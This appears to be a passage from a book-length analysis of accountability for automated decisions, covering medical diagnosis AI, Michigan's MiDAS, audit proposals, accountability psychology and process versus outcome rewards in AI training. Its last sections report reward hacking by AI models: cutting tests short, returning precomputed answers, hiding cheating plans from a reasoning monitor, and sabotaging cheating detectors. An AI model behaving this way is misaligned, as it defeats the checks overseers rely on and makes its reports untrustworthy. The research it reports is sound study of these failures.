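### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).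 On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The doctors who got 36% right were allowed to consult reference materials. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, adds that doctors without them got only 22% of the 304 hard cases right. Microsoft used the 22% figure when it announced that its system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. The system was about 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors who could look things up. Even 36% may be too low a standard, because the doctors were generalists and the report mentions the objection that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams.

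The simulation also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. In a published case, someone has already described the symptoms clearly and established the diagnosis. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or have two illnesses at once. Nearly every patient in the hard cases has something unusual, so the cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who has a cold. The emergency cases help with this because they are closer to what doctors usually see.

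Above all, patients want to get better, and a correct diagnosis is only a step towards that. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. For now, the Swedish breast cancer trial is better evidence, because its researchers counted cancers in women over two years. Microsoft's result is impressive and justifies a clinical trial, but under London's own conditions a hospital could not skip that trial.

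### What Michigan's files did not show

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The software compared what claimants reported with what employers reported about their pay. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

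Some of the discrepancies in these cases came from the software, which had spread a worker's pay evenly over three months and so counted the person as earning during weeks when they had no job. Each case could still look orderly, with a discrepancy, a questionnaire, a deadline and a finding in the file.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud. A wider review in 2017 found an error rate of 85% among about 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% among another 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but wrongly accusing people in almost half of cases is still disastrous. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

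A careful judge could have condemned MiDAS on its procedure alone, because a person who never saw the questionnaire had no chance to answer it. But nobody could have told from a single file whether this had happened to one claimant or tens of thousands. The reviewers found that out by checking the findings in bulk. Their figures are weaker evidence than a count of repaid loans, because nobody observed fraud directly. Officials re-examined the cases and reached a different conclusion, which could sometimes be wrong too.

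The state would have learned much less if it had measured the wrong result, such as revenue. MiDAS brought in tens of millions of dollars in penalties, so by that measure it was a success.

### One person and the average

Suppose the lender's staff used to refuse 80 out of every 1,000 firms that would have repaid, and its agent refuses only 50. That is an improvement, but the agent may refuse some firms that the staff would have approved. Perhaps 20 firms would have been refused either way, 60 get a loan because of the agent, and 30 lose one that the staff would have granted. The overall improvement does not help the owners of those 30 firms.

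Supporters of results can reply that going back to the staff would harm twice as many sound firms, whose owners are just as real but harder to identify. They can also propose compensating those who lose out, as strict liability does for people hurt in accidents. Compensation works reasonably well for a dented car but badly for a refused loan, because to compensate the 30 firms, the lender would have to know which of the firms it turned down would have repaid.

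A good average is even less of a defence if the mistakes follow a pattern. An agent could make fewer errors than the staff in total and still make most of its errors in one part of town. Checking the results for each group separately would reveal this, which is the idea behind disparate impact. Someone would still have to decide which differences between groups are unfair.

That is harder than it sounds. Suppose the agent rates firms as high or low risk in two districts, and in both, 60% of high-risk firms default and 20% of low-risk ones do. It rates 50 of 100 firms as high risk in the harbour district and 20 of 100 in the suburbs. Of the 60 harbour firms that would repay, it rates 20 as high risk, or one in three. Of the 72 suburban firms that would repay, it rates 8 as high risk, or one in nine. A firm that would repay is therefore three times as likely to be rated high risk if it is in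 the harbour district, although the ratings are equally reliable in both places.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used in Florida's courts was almost twice as likely to wrongly mark Black defendants as future reoffenders as it was white defendants. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. More data would not settle which standard is right.

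People also disagree about which results should count. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash figures leave out robotaxis that block bike lanes and emergency vehicles, or add to traffic by driving empty. It also calls the average human driver far too low a standard when public transport is much safer. Koopman would rather count deaths per person than per mile, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis might lead people to travel more. Waymo looks much better on some of these measures of results than on others.

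The public lender faces the same choice, between the jobs the minister wants and the repayment the auditor wants. The agent's repayment record can't show which goal should come first, and its designers can't decide that either. Someone with authority has to decide what the lender is for, and should give reasons for the decision. But a legislature or regulator can do that once, in public, for thousands of loans, which is much easier than writing a convincing justification for each one.

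## The case for auditing the system instead of each decision

Once the lender's purpose is decided, someone has to check that its agent serves that purpose. A judge can't tell from one refusal how often the agent misreads figures, and a supervisor gets repayment data late and only for firms that received a loan. Supporters of a third position would test the agent on many files at once, and would judge the lender by whether it had tested the agent properly before relying on it. American lawyers developed this idea in the 1970s for offices full of human decision-makers.

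### Quality control for disability claims

When the US Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, they can ask for a hearing before one of the agency's own judges and can later go to federal court. Jerry Mashaw doubted that these hearings did much for accuracy, although in 2001 he would argue that authorities owe people reasons even when the reasons change nothing. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), he pointed out that a hearing can correct only the errors that a claimant contests. He wanted agencies to sample their decisions, measure how many were wrong and deal with the causes, as a factory does with faulty parts.

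The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, had recommended something similar a year earlier. *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) called for agencies to measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions statistically and use the results to improve them. ACUS was concerned that many claimants lacked the money or help to appeal.

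Mashaw and his colleagues concluded in 1978 that court review of disability claims was not worth what it cost, and more recent figures support them. Social Security's judges decided 629,337 claims in 2013, or nearly 540 each, and federal courts reviewed about 3% of their decisions, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*. Only claimants can appeal, so the courts never see a benefit that a judge granted by mistake. Results also depend heavily on which judge a claimant gets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that judges' approval rates for typical claims ranged from 37% to 82%, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

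*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) starts by calculating how much an agency should spend on getting decisions right. An average claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. If a mistake costs $30,000, making decisions 1% more accurate saves $300 per claim, which would justify spending 60% more on each one.

Mashaw then rejected the calculation, because a benefit paid by mistake moves money from taxpayers to a claimant and doesn't destroy it. The harm depends on how much more good the money would do in one place than in the other. Refusing someone who is severely disabled is a terrible mistake, while refusing someone just over the legal threshold does society little more harm than approving someone just under it. Mistakes in close cases are also the hardest to find. Mashaw therefore thought it sensible for reviewers to concentrate on clear errors.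 Most of the cases that reached a hearing were close, so he thought hearings served mainly to make the result acceptable to people.

By this reasoning, the lender's auditors should worry more about a healthy firm that the agent refused after dropping a zero from its sales than about a firm just inside the risk limit. That is a good way to set priorities, but the person just over the threshold loses the same $30,000 as anyone else, even though the harm to society is small.

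### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

Quality control can also fail. The clearest evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from American veterans who were refused benefits. The Board picked about 5% of its cases at random for review, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*. A team of experienced lawyers read the draft decisions in those cases and wrote to the judge about any legal error, so that the judge could correct it before the veteran received the decision.

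The Board chose cases for review at random, so they differed from the rest only in having been reviewed. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues used this to test the programme on more than 500,000 cases in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). If the reviewers were preventing errors, veterans should have appealed against reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have sent them back less often, but the study found neither effect.

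The reason seems to have been that the Board reported the share of drafts without errors as its accuracy rate, so every error the reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. In a companion study, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) concluded from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office, and Medical Xpress (2019) reports that he called the accuracy figure essentially arbitrary. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* points out that in 2018 the Board decided 62% more cases than the year before and still reported 94% accuracy. Ames and his colleagues concluded that the programme served to reassure Congress.

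The programme still had serious problems several years later. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the Board had reported 91.9% accuracy in 2022 for appeals under its new procedure. But the court had sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the Board's decisions that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022. Both figures can be right, because veterans presumably appeal the worst decisions. The Board's reviewers also counted only errors they considered "undebatable", while about three quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations.

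GAO also found that judges could ignore the reviewers' advice and that the Board did not track whether they did. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined.

This is strong evidence against one programme but much weaker evidence against sampling, because the researchers used random sampling to discover that the programme did nothing. According to *Veterans' Benefits*, a new quality programme tested elsewhere in the same department in 1998 found that regional offices got fewer than 70% of disability decisions right. Such a low figure suggests that the new programme was not meant only to reassure Congress.

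Social Security's appeals office had more success. It recorded why cases came back and compared the reasons across hearing offices. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all the errors were accidental and that many probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right answer. The office rewrote its guidance and training in response. It later introduced Insight, an AI tool that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problem and alerts the writer but doesn't recommend a result. Internal studies found that staff who used Insight worked faster and corrected more problems. However, the chapter was written partly by people who had worked on these projects. There has also been little formal evaluation, and nobody has put Insight through a randomised test like the one the Board's programme failed.

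### A file on the model

Auditors can test an AI system in ways they can't test a judge. They can give the lender's agent the same application twice, or change only the postcode, and see if the answer changes. They can also invent a thousand firms and submit all their applications overnight. None of these tests requires knowing which firms would have repaid.

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, wants to build such tests into American administrative law. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, he proposes that an agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. For the lender, the file would look something like this:

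| Part of the file | What the lender would record |
|---|---|
| Role | What the agent decides, whether employees review it and how often they overrule it |
| Data | Which past loans it learned from, and what is missing from them |
| Performance | Its error rates, including for different groups and types of case |
| Stress tests | How it handles strange or deliberately misleading applications |
| Monitoring | How the lender would notice that it was getting worse |
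| Explanations | What the lender can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable that is |
| Changes | Every update, and the reason for it |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system, who may change it and who deals with problems |
| Suppliers | What the seller allows others to inspect, and what it keeps secret |

The amount of detail in the file would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a thorough file, and one that sorts the post would not. The file would become part of the record that judges examine, so someone who challenged a decision could argue that the agency had tested the system badly or ignored a known fault.

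If an agency followed the required audit procedures and an independent party confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not just by saying that AI is unreliable. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audit.

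Caputo rejected the more obvious solution of having the agency explain each AI decision in words a judge can follow, because a system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove the decision. Such an explanation would not show the judge whether the system worked. He would still keep these explanations in the file, together with their known limitations, and have someone check their citations against the record and test the claimed reasons against how the system handles similar cases. If the agency attributes a refusal to falling sales, for example, an auditor can restore the earlier sales figure and see whether the system still refuses.

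An audit can also show whether human reviewers are really checking the AI's recommendations, which judges rarely ask. For example, an auditor can see that an official approved 200 recommendations in an hour and overruled none.

Caputo's proposal therefore combines the two older positions. He would judge the machine largely by its measured results and the agency by its procedure for measuring them.

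### When new software amounts to a new rule

Software changes more often than rules do, so last year's audit may describe a system that no longer exists. Auditing every small update from scratch would be unreasonable, and Caputo would require new procedure only when a change is material. He would judge that by whether the change shifts approval rates by more than a preset threshold, whether the system relies on different factors, whether some groups do worse, and whether the developers have replaced the basic design.

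Suppose an update leaves the lender's approval rate at 40% but makes the agent give more weight to repayment history and less to sales. Firms would now need to send different evidence. The lender would have to update the file, announce the change and explain what effect it expected. Caputo reasons that changing how a system applies a rule can amount to changing the rule, even if the wording stays the same.

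The first and third of these effects are fairly easy to measure, because the lender can run the old and new versions on the same applications. A change in the factors the system relies on is harder to establish. Caputo suggests comparing the two versions' internal activity on a fixed set of cases, but acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models. Varying one fact at a time would be cruder but probably more useful for now.

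### What would make the proposal fail

Administrative law already suffers from too much procedure, and a nine-part file adds more. Caputo accepts this. He writes that his proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, and that otherwise the file becomes just another layer of paperwork.

He gives three reasons for optimism. Checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it, an audit can be standardised and reused across systems and cases, and overseers can compare auditors' conclusions with what happens later. The first reason is convincing for a citation or a sales figure, but less so for a refused loan, where the checker might have to redo the whole credit assessment and still not know what the firm would have done.

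Suppose a full audit costs 200,000 euros and the lender's agent decides 10,000 applications a year. One audit a year adds 20 euros to the cost of each application. If the lender makes a material change every month and each change requires a new full audit, the added cost rises to 240 euros, and paying someone to read the files might be cheaper. There would also be many systems to audit. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Nobody yet knows how auditing costs will change, but Caputo's claim has the merit that it can be tested against experience.

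### Regulating how firms manage risk

Regulators have tried a related approach on private firms. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described rules that require a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep records. The rules don't prescribe the technology a firm must use or the result it must achieve. Food companies in many countries work under rules like these. A maker of cooked chicken, for example, must identify the step at which bacteria could survive, set a minimum temperature for it, monitor that temperature and decide in advance what to do if the oven is too cool.

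Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach worked best where firms differ too much for one set of instructions and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions hold for many AI systems, and Caputo describes his proposal as related to this approach. Some evidence suggests the approach can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories cut their toxic releases more in American states that required pollution-prevention plans than elsewhere, although the effect faded after about six years.

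Governments have begun to apply the approach to their own AI. Canada has required a risk assessment for automated decisions since 2019, with stricter duties as the risk rises, and ACUS (2024) published a report recommending it as a model. But a firm that plans its own controls knows more about them than the regulator does. Selbst warns that such assessments depend on the developer's knowledge and cooperation, which a company's incentives can undermine.

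In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued that a reviewer who looks only at the model misses many of the choices that matter. For a credit agent, these include whether to buy it, which loans it learns from, where to set the risk limit and when an employee should step in. They wanted organisations to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning the system to investigating its mistakes, so that different overseers could each examine the part relevant to them.

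Reviewability in this sense covers what happened in a particular case as well as how the system performs in general. Suppose the lender's agent overlooks a signed contract. Caputo's file might show that the agent misses 2% of attached documents, which helps the supervisor, but the owner needs a record that it missed this contract.

### Audits that change nothing

Any of these schemes could be reduced to filling in forms. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) warns that safeguards for government AI may prove "performative and ineffective", which fairly describes what happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A more recent example is New York City, which since 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found 18 published audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether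 the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

The best reply is that people can test audits too. A supervisor could slip applications with known errors into the auditor's sample and count how many the auditor finds. It could also have auditors examine a random half of the lender's branches and check whether the other half makes more mistakes. The Board's programme ran for years before researchers ran an equivalent test, although the Board already had the data. It would also help if the people looking for errors were not those whose reputations suffer when errors are found.

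Even an honest auditor may depend on the organisation it audits. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Caputo expects audit units inside agencies to lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. He would add outside government auditors such as GAO and a central body for the systems with the greatest impact. He would also write audit rights into supplier contracts. Independence alone is not enough. GAO found gaps in the Board's data but could only make recommendations, and the Board rejected one, to study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently. Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would have more to lose, because courts could stop deferring to it after a bad audit.

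To overcome that same deference, the owner of the refused firm would have to find a specific flaw in a technical file, possibly with the help of an expert who charges more than the loan is worth.

### The firm outside the sample

Even a good audit can miss an injustice. Suppose auditors check 300 of the agent's 10,000 decisions and find no errors. The error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or around 100 wrong decisions. If a software fault affects only 20 firms, the auditors have a slightly better than even chance of missing all of them, though the firms' owners would notice.

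The lender could respond by having a second AI system check every decision, which Caputo thinks may become affordable. This would help catch dropped zeros and overlooked attachments, but would help less with mistakes that both systems tend to make.

Complaints are a cheaper way to find problems that a sample misses. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* accepts much of Mashaw's scepticism about courts' ability to correct individual errors, but defends court review as a way to find recurring problems. A judge who sees a series of appeals may notice that they all involve the same biased official or misleading guidance document, and can press the agency to deal with it. Ames and his colleagues likewise concluded that accuracy requires outside intervention as well as internal management. So even someone who cares only about the system has a reason to let individuals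 appeal.

Mashaw recognized that a system can produce good overall results and still fail to give individuals what they are owed. He considered giving every disability judge a quota, such as approving 35% of claims, which would have removed most of the differences between judges. He rejected the idea because the law entitles each disabled person to benefits, regardless of how many others apply that month.

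When an audit finds a fault, the people it harmed benefit only if someone reopens their cases. Caputo would be cautious about cancelling every decision a faulty system has made, because this could leave millions of people in limbo, including many the fault never affected. He would often prefer judges to send the matter back while the decisions stay in force, unless the system had systematically refused people who were entitled to benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency had to re-examine more than 22,000 fraud findings. If the lender has kept the old applications, it can run them through the corrected agent and write to every firm whose answer changes.

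## Which kind of accountability leads to better decisions

A lender that expects to answer for its agent may run the agent more carefully. People who would judge the lender by its reasons and those who would judge it by its results both count on this, but they disagree about which kind of accountability works better. Psychologists have compared the two since the early 1990s. AI developers face a related choice in training, where they can reward a system for taking correct steps or for reaching correct answers.

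### Early experiments on process and outcome

In a typical experiment, researchers ask volunteers to make a series of judgements. Beforehand, they tell some volunteers to expect to explain how they reached their judgements, often in an interview. They tell others that the researchers will look only at how accurate their judgements are.

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared accountability for process with accountability for outcomes, using volunteers who estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. In their first experiment, people who had to explain their process gave better-calibrated answers, meaning that things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability adds pressure but no guidance. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that process accountability made people less willing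 to put more money into a failing investment, while outcome accountability tended to make them more willing.

Some psychologists suspected that people judged by results were too stressed to think clearly. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on these experiments, Sluga (2021) found only one study that had measured stress. In that study, stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability.

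The early experiments are a poor guide to real organisations for two reasons, according to Patil and colleagues. The volunteers usually didn't know what the researchers considered a good process, so the safest way to prepare was to look at the problem from several sides. Employees usually do know, because their employer has rules, and they can follow those rules without thinking much. The researchers may also have treated the groups differently. People judged by their process often got an interview with someone who was interested in their thinking, while people judged by their results sometimes got only a bonus for being right. Part of the benefit of being judged by process may therefore have come from feeling respected.

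Sluga points out another problem with the 1996 experiment, in which the outcome group competed for prizes that went to the five most accurate people. Such a contest rewards gambling, because someone who claims to be 100% confident when they are only 70% confident will be less accurate on average but more likely to finish in the top five.

Most of the studies also compared the two kinds of accountability only with each other, so if the process group did better, process accountability may have improved decisions or outcome accountability may have made them worse.

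### Tasks where explaining helps less

In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), Bart de Langhe and colleagues tested whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Volunteers in three studies made predictions from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue counted separately, as if high debts always added ten points to a firm's risk. In the complex tasks, the clues interacted, as if high debts were harmless while sales were growing but dangerous once sales fell.

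Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in the simple tasks but not in the complex ones. De Langhe and colleagues explained that people who have to justify themselves weigh each clue more carefully, which is enough when the clues add up. When clues interact, people rely more on comparing the case with similar ones they remember, and having to explain themselves doesn't improve that. Judging credit risk probably involves both kinds of thinking, so a loan officer who can defend every item on a checklist may still misjudge the firm.

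Each kind of accountability also seems to encourage its own mistakes. When conditions change, people can follow the rules too closely or stray too far from them. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that process accountability encouraged the first mistake and outcome accountability the second. A loan officer judged by process might refuse a sound firm whose sales fell only because its street was closed for repairs. One judged by repayment might abandon a good rule after three lucky exceptions. Which mistake does more harm depends on how good the rules are and how much of the result is luck. It also depends on colleagues, because changing the group's norms could weaken both tendencies.

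Some of the early findings have not held up well. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated Simonson and Staw's investment experiment as closely as they could and found no effect, then found none again with more people and stronger accountability. Sluga repeated one of de Langhe's simple tasks and found an advantage for process accountability about half as large as the original, with much weaker statistical support. In another of his experiments, volunteers combined past records with feedback on their own decisions, and those judged by outcome did slightly better, even in a version of the task that he had expected to favour process accountability.

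Sluga concluded that the differences in his own studies were small, variable and as likely to favour one kind of accountability as the other. He suspects that process accountability looked better in the published research partly because researchers rarely repeated one another's experiments and because studies that found no effect tended to stay unpublished.

He also tested 42 loan officers from one bank, who chose the better loan candidate from each of thirty pairs of invented companies. He told some to decide as if they would have to defend their choices to the bank's credit committee, and told others that nobody would evaluate them. The first group may have looked at slightly more information, but the sample was too small to be sure. Nearly all the officers read almost everything anyway, and most read it in the order it appeared on the screen instead of starting with what they considered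 most important.

Accountability of any kind may do little to improve judgement on some tasks. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, reports that holding people accountable generally did not help on very random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made their judgement worse.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments took a single session, which gave people little chance to learn from their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran one that lasted ten months. Their 1,850 volunteers, most of them American men with university degrees, took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Between August 2014 and June 2015 they could answer up to 137 questions about world events,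 such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year. They gave their answers as probabilities, could write down their reasons and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups of about equal size. They judged one group only by the accuracy of its forecasts, another only by its forecasting process, and the third, the hybrid group, by both equally. About two thirds of the volunteers worked in teams and the rest alone, but this did not significantly change how the three kinds of accountability compared.

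The researchers had to turn a good process into a number. People in the process and hybrid groups received a process score between 0 and 100 every month, and half of it came from counting what they did:

- how many forecasts they made per question
- how many links they put in their written reasons
- how many relevant news stories they opened on the site
- how many longer comments they wrote

The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the three previous years of the tournament. They scored people on teams on a few additional measures. The volunteers knew roughly how this half of the score worked but not which activities counted, which made it harder to raise the score just by clicking on news stories.

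The other half came from fellow trained forecasters, who read the written reasons without seeing the author's name or forecast. On average, about eleven of them rated each piece from one to five, based on how useful it was and how well the author had applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on how far a forecast was from what happened. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance of happening, and so a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, the first number was 0.2 too low and the second was 0.2 too high. Squaring both errors and adding them gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the event doesn't happen, both errors are 0.8 and the score is 1.28. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. People get the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe, so a gamble that might win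 a contest would worsen their average score.

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each one and scored the averages. They also counted how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading someone's reasons.

| Judged by | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led a rater to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
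| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group judged by outcome was the most accurate. Its lead over the process group was modest, roughly the difference between giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 63% chance and giving it a 59% chance. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller and was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those judged only by outcome.

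Individual forecasters judged by process were about as accurate as those judged by outcome on questions asked early in the season, but less accurate on later ones. The earlier experiments could not fully show this effect of timing. Chang and colleagues think that people judged by outcome were freer to try new methods and drop those that didn't work. People in every group who reported using the training more were also more accurate, so the rules had some value, but rewarding people for following them did not produce the best forecasters.

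Process accountability had a different benefit, as people who had to justify their thinking wrote reasons that were more useful to others. When a reader changed a forecast, the change made it more accurate 85% of the time. Each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group the writer belonged to, so the process group's advantage was in persuading readers to make changes. An organisation that depends on people learning from one another might still accept slightly worse individual forecasts for this benefit.

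Chang and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only one version of each kind of accountability, and that better guidelines or more personal feedback might have helped the process group. Some evidence suggests the guidelines were weak. A separate group that was judged by outcome but had not taken the 90-minute course scored 0.269, about the same as the trained group's 0.277. However, the course had improved accuracy in earlier years.

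The researchers also acknowledged that their tournament was well suited to learning from results. Every question had a clear answer, and the people judged by accuracy received a new score about three times a month. A loan officer at the public lender would wait two years to find out whether a firm repaid, and would never find out whether the firms they refused would have repaid. The experiment is therefore good evidence for judging people by results when results arrive often, but much weaker evidence when they arrive late or not at all.

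### Rewarding steps or answers in AI training

Developers often improve AI systems with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can score only the final answer, or they can score each step leading to it.

An answer can be right for the wrong reason. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who marks only the answer would reward a method that fails on almost every other fraction.

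In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared these approaches on school maths problems. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and one that learned from worked solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. But when the answer was right, the first model had made a mistake in its working 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. The study's best results were 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty working, both achieved with the help of another model that picked out good solutions.

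A year later Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging steps could also produce more correct answers. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder maths problems. They trained one checking model on these judgements and another only on whether the final answers were right. Each checker then chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The checker trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. The comparison wasn't entirely fair because the two had learned from different collections of solutions, but training on steps also did better in a smaller experiment that corrected for this.

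This is probably because judging each step shows where a solution went wrong. Scoring only the answer gives a nearly perfect solution with a slip in the last line the same score as nonsense.

The next big advance came mostly from rewarding answers, even though these results had made step-based training look like the better method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but not for the quality of that reasoning. During training, the model's single-attempt success rate on problems from an American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found that they were hard to define, that it was hard to judge whether they were correct, and that the model could learn to exploit whatever did the judging.

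R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. The forecasting tournament had a similar trade-off, since the people judged only by accuracy made the best forecasts but wrote the least persuasive reasons.

Answer-based training needs an answer that somebody can check. A mathematical proof doesn't have a final number to compare with a key, so in November 2025 DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with a checker that read whole proofs and looked for gaps, and trained another model to check whether the gaps were real. The system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Judging the reasoning worked here because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a step valid. Credit experts have no comparable test for whether a street closure excuses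 a fall in sales.

### The right result by the wrong means

A system rewarded for results may find a way to get the reward without doing the work, which developers call reward hacking. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that was supposed to write programs to pass a set of tests. It learned to make some programs quit before all the tests had run, which the scoring software recorded as a success.

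METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found similar behaviour that June in OpenAI's model o3. In one task, the model was supposed to speed up a calculation, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. METR suspected that the rates differed partly because the model could see how the first set would be scored. Yet when METR asked the model ten times whether such a solution was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

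In *ImpossibleBench*, published in October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini changed programming tests to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of realistic tasks. A strict order to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from more than 90% to about 1% on some of the simpler tasks, but helped much less on the realistic ones.

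Penalising bad reasoning may seem the obvious remedy, but Baker and his colleagues found that it can backfire. Their model often wrote openly in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it cheated less at first, but under continued training it learned to cheat without writing about it. The penalty had improved what the reasoning looked like more than what the model did. (Whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its output is a separate question.)

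Human judges can cause the same problem. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model to win people's approval made it more convincing without making it more accurate. On difficult questions about a text, people became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer. A lender that rewarded its agent for explanations reviewers liked might likewise get more convincing explanations without better decisions.

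A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave more widely. When the researchers asked it to work on software meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated on the tasks themselves.

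### From forecasters and training to a lender

The forecasting tournament and the training of R1-Zero do not test the same theory. Accountability works on people who expect to be judged. A director who knows that a court may question her can change how the lender works before anyone sues. The lender's agent has no career to protect, and a court judgment does not change how it decides unless someone retrains it, changes its instructions or switches it off. Training changes the system itself and strengthens whatever earned the reward, including tricks the developers never thought of.

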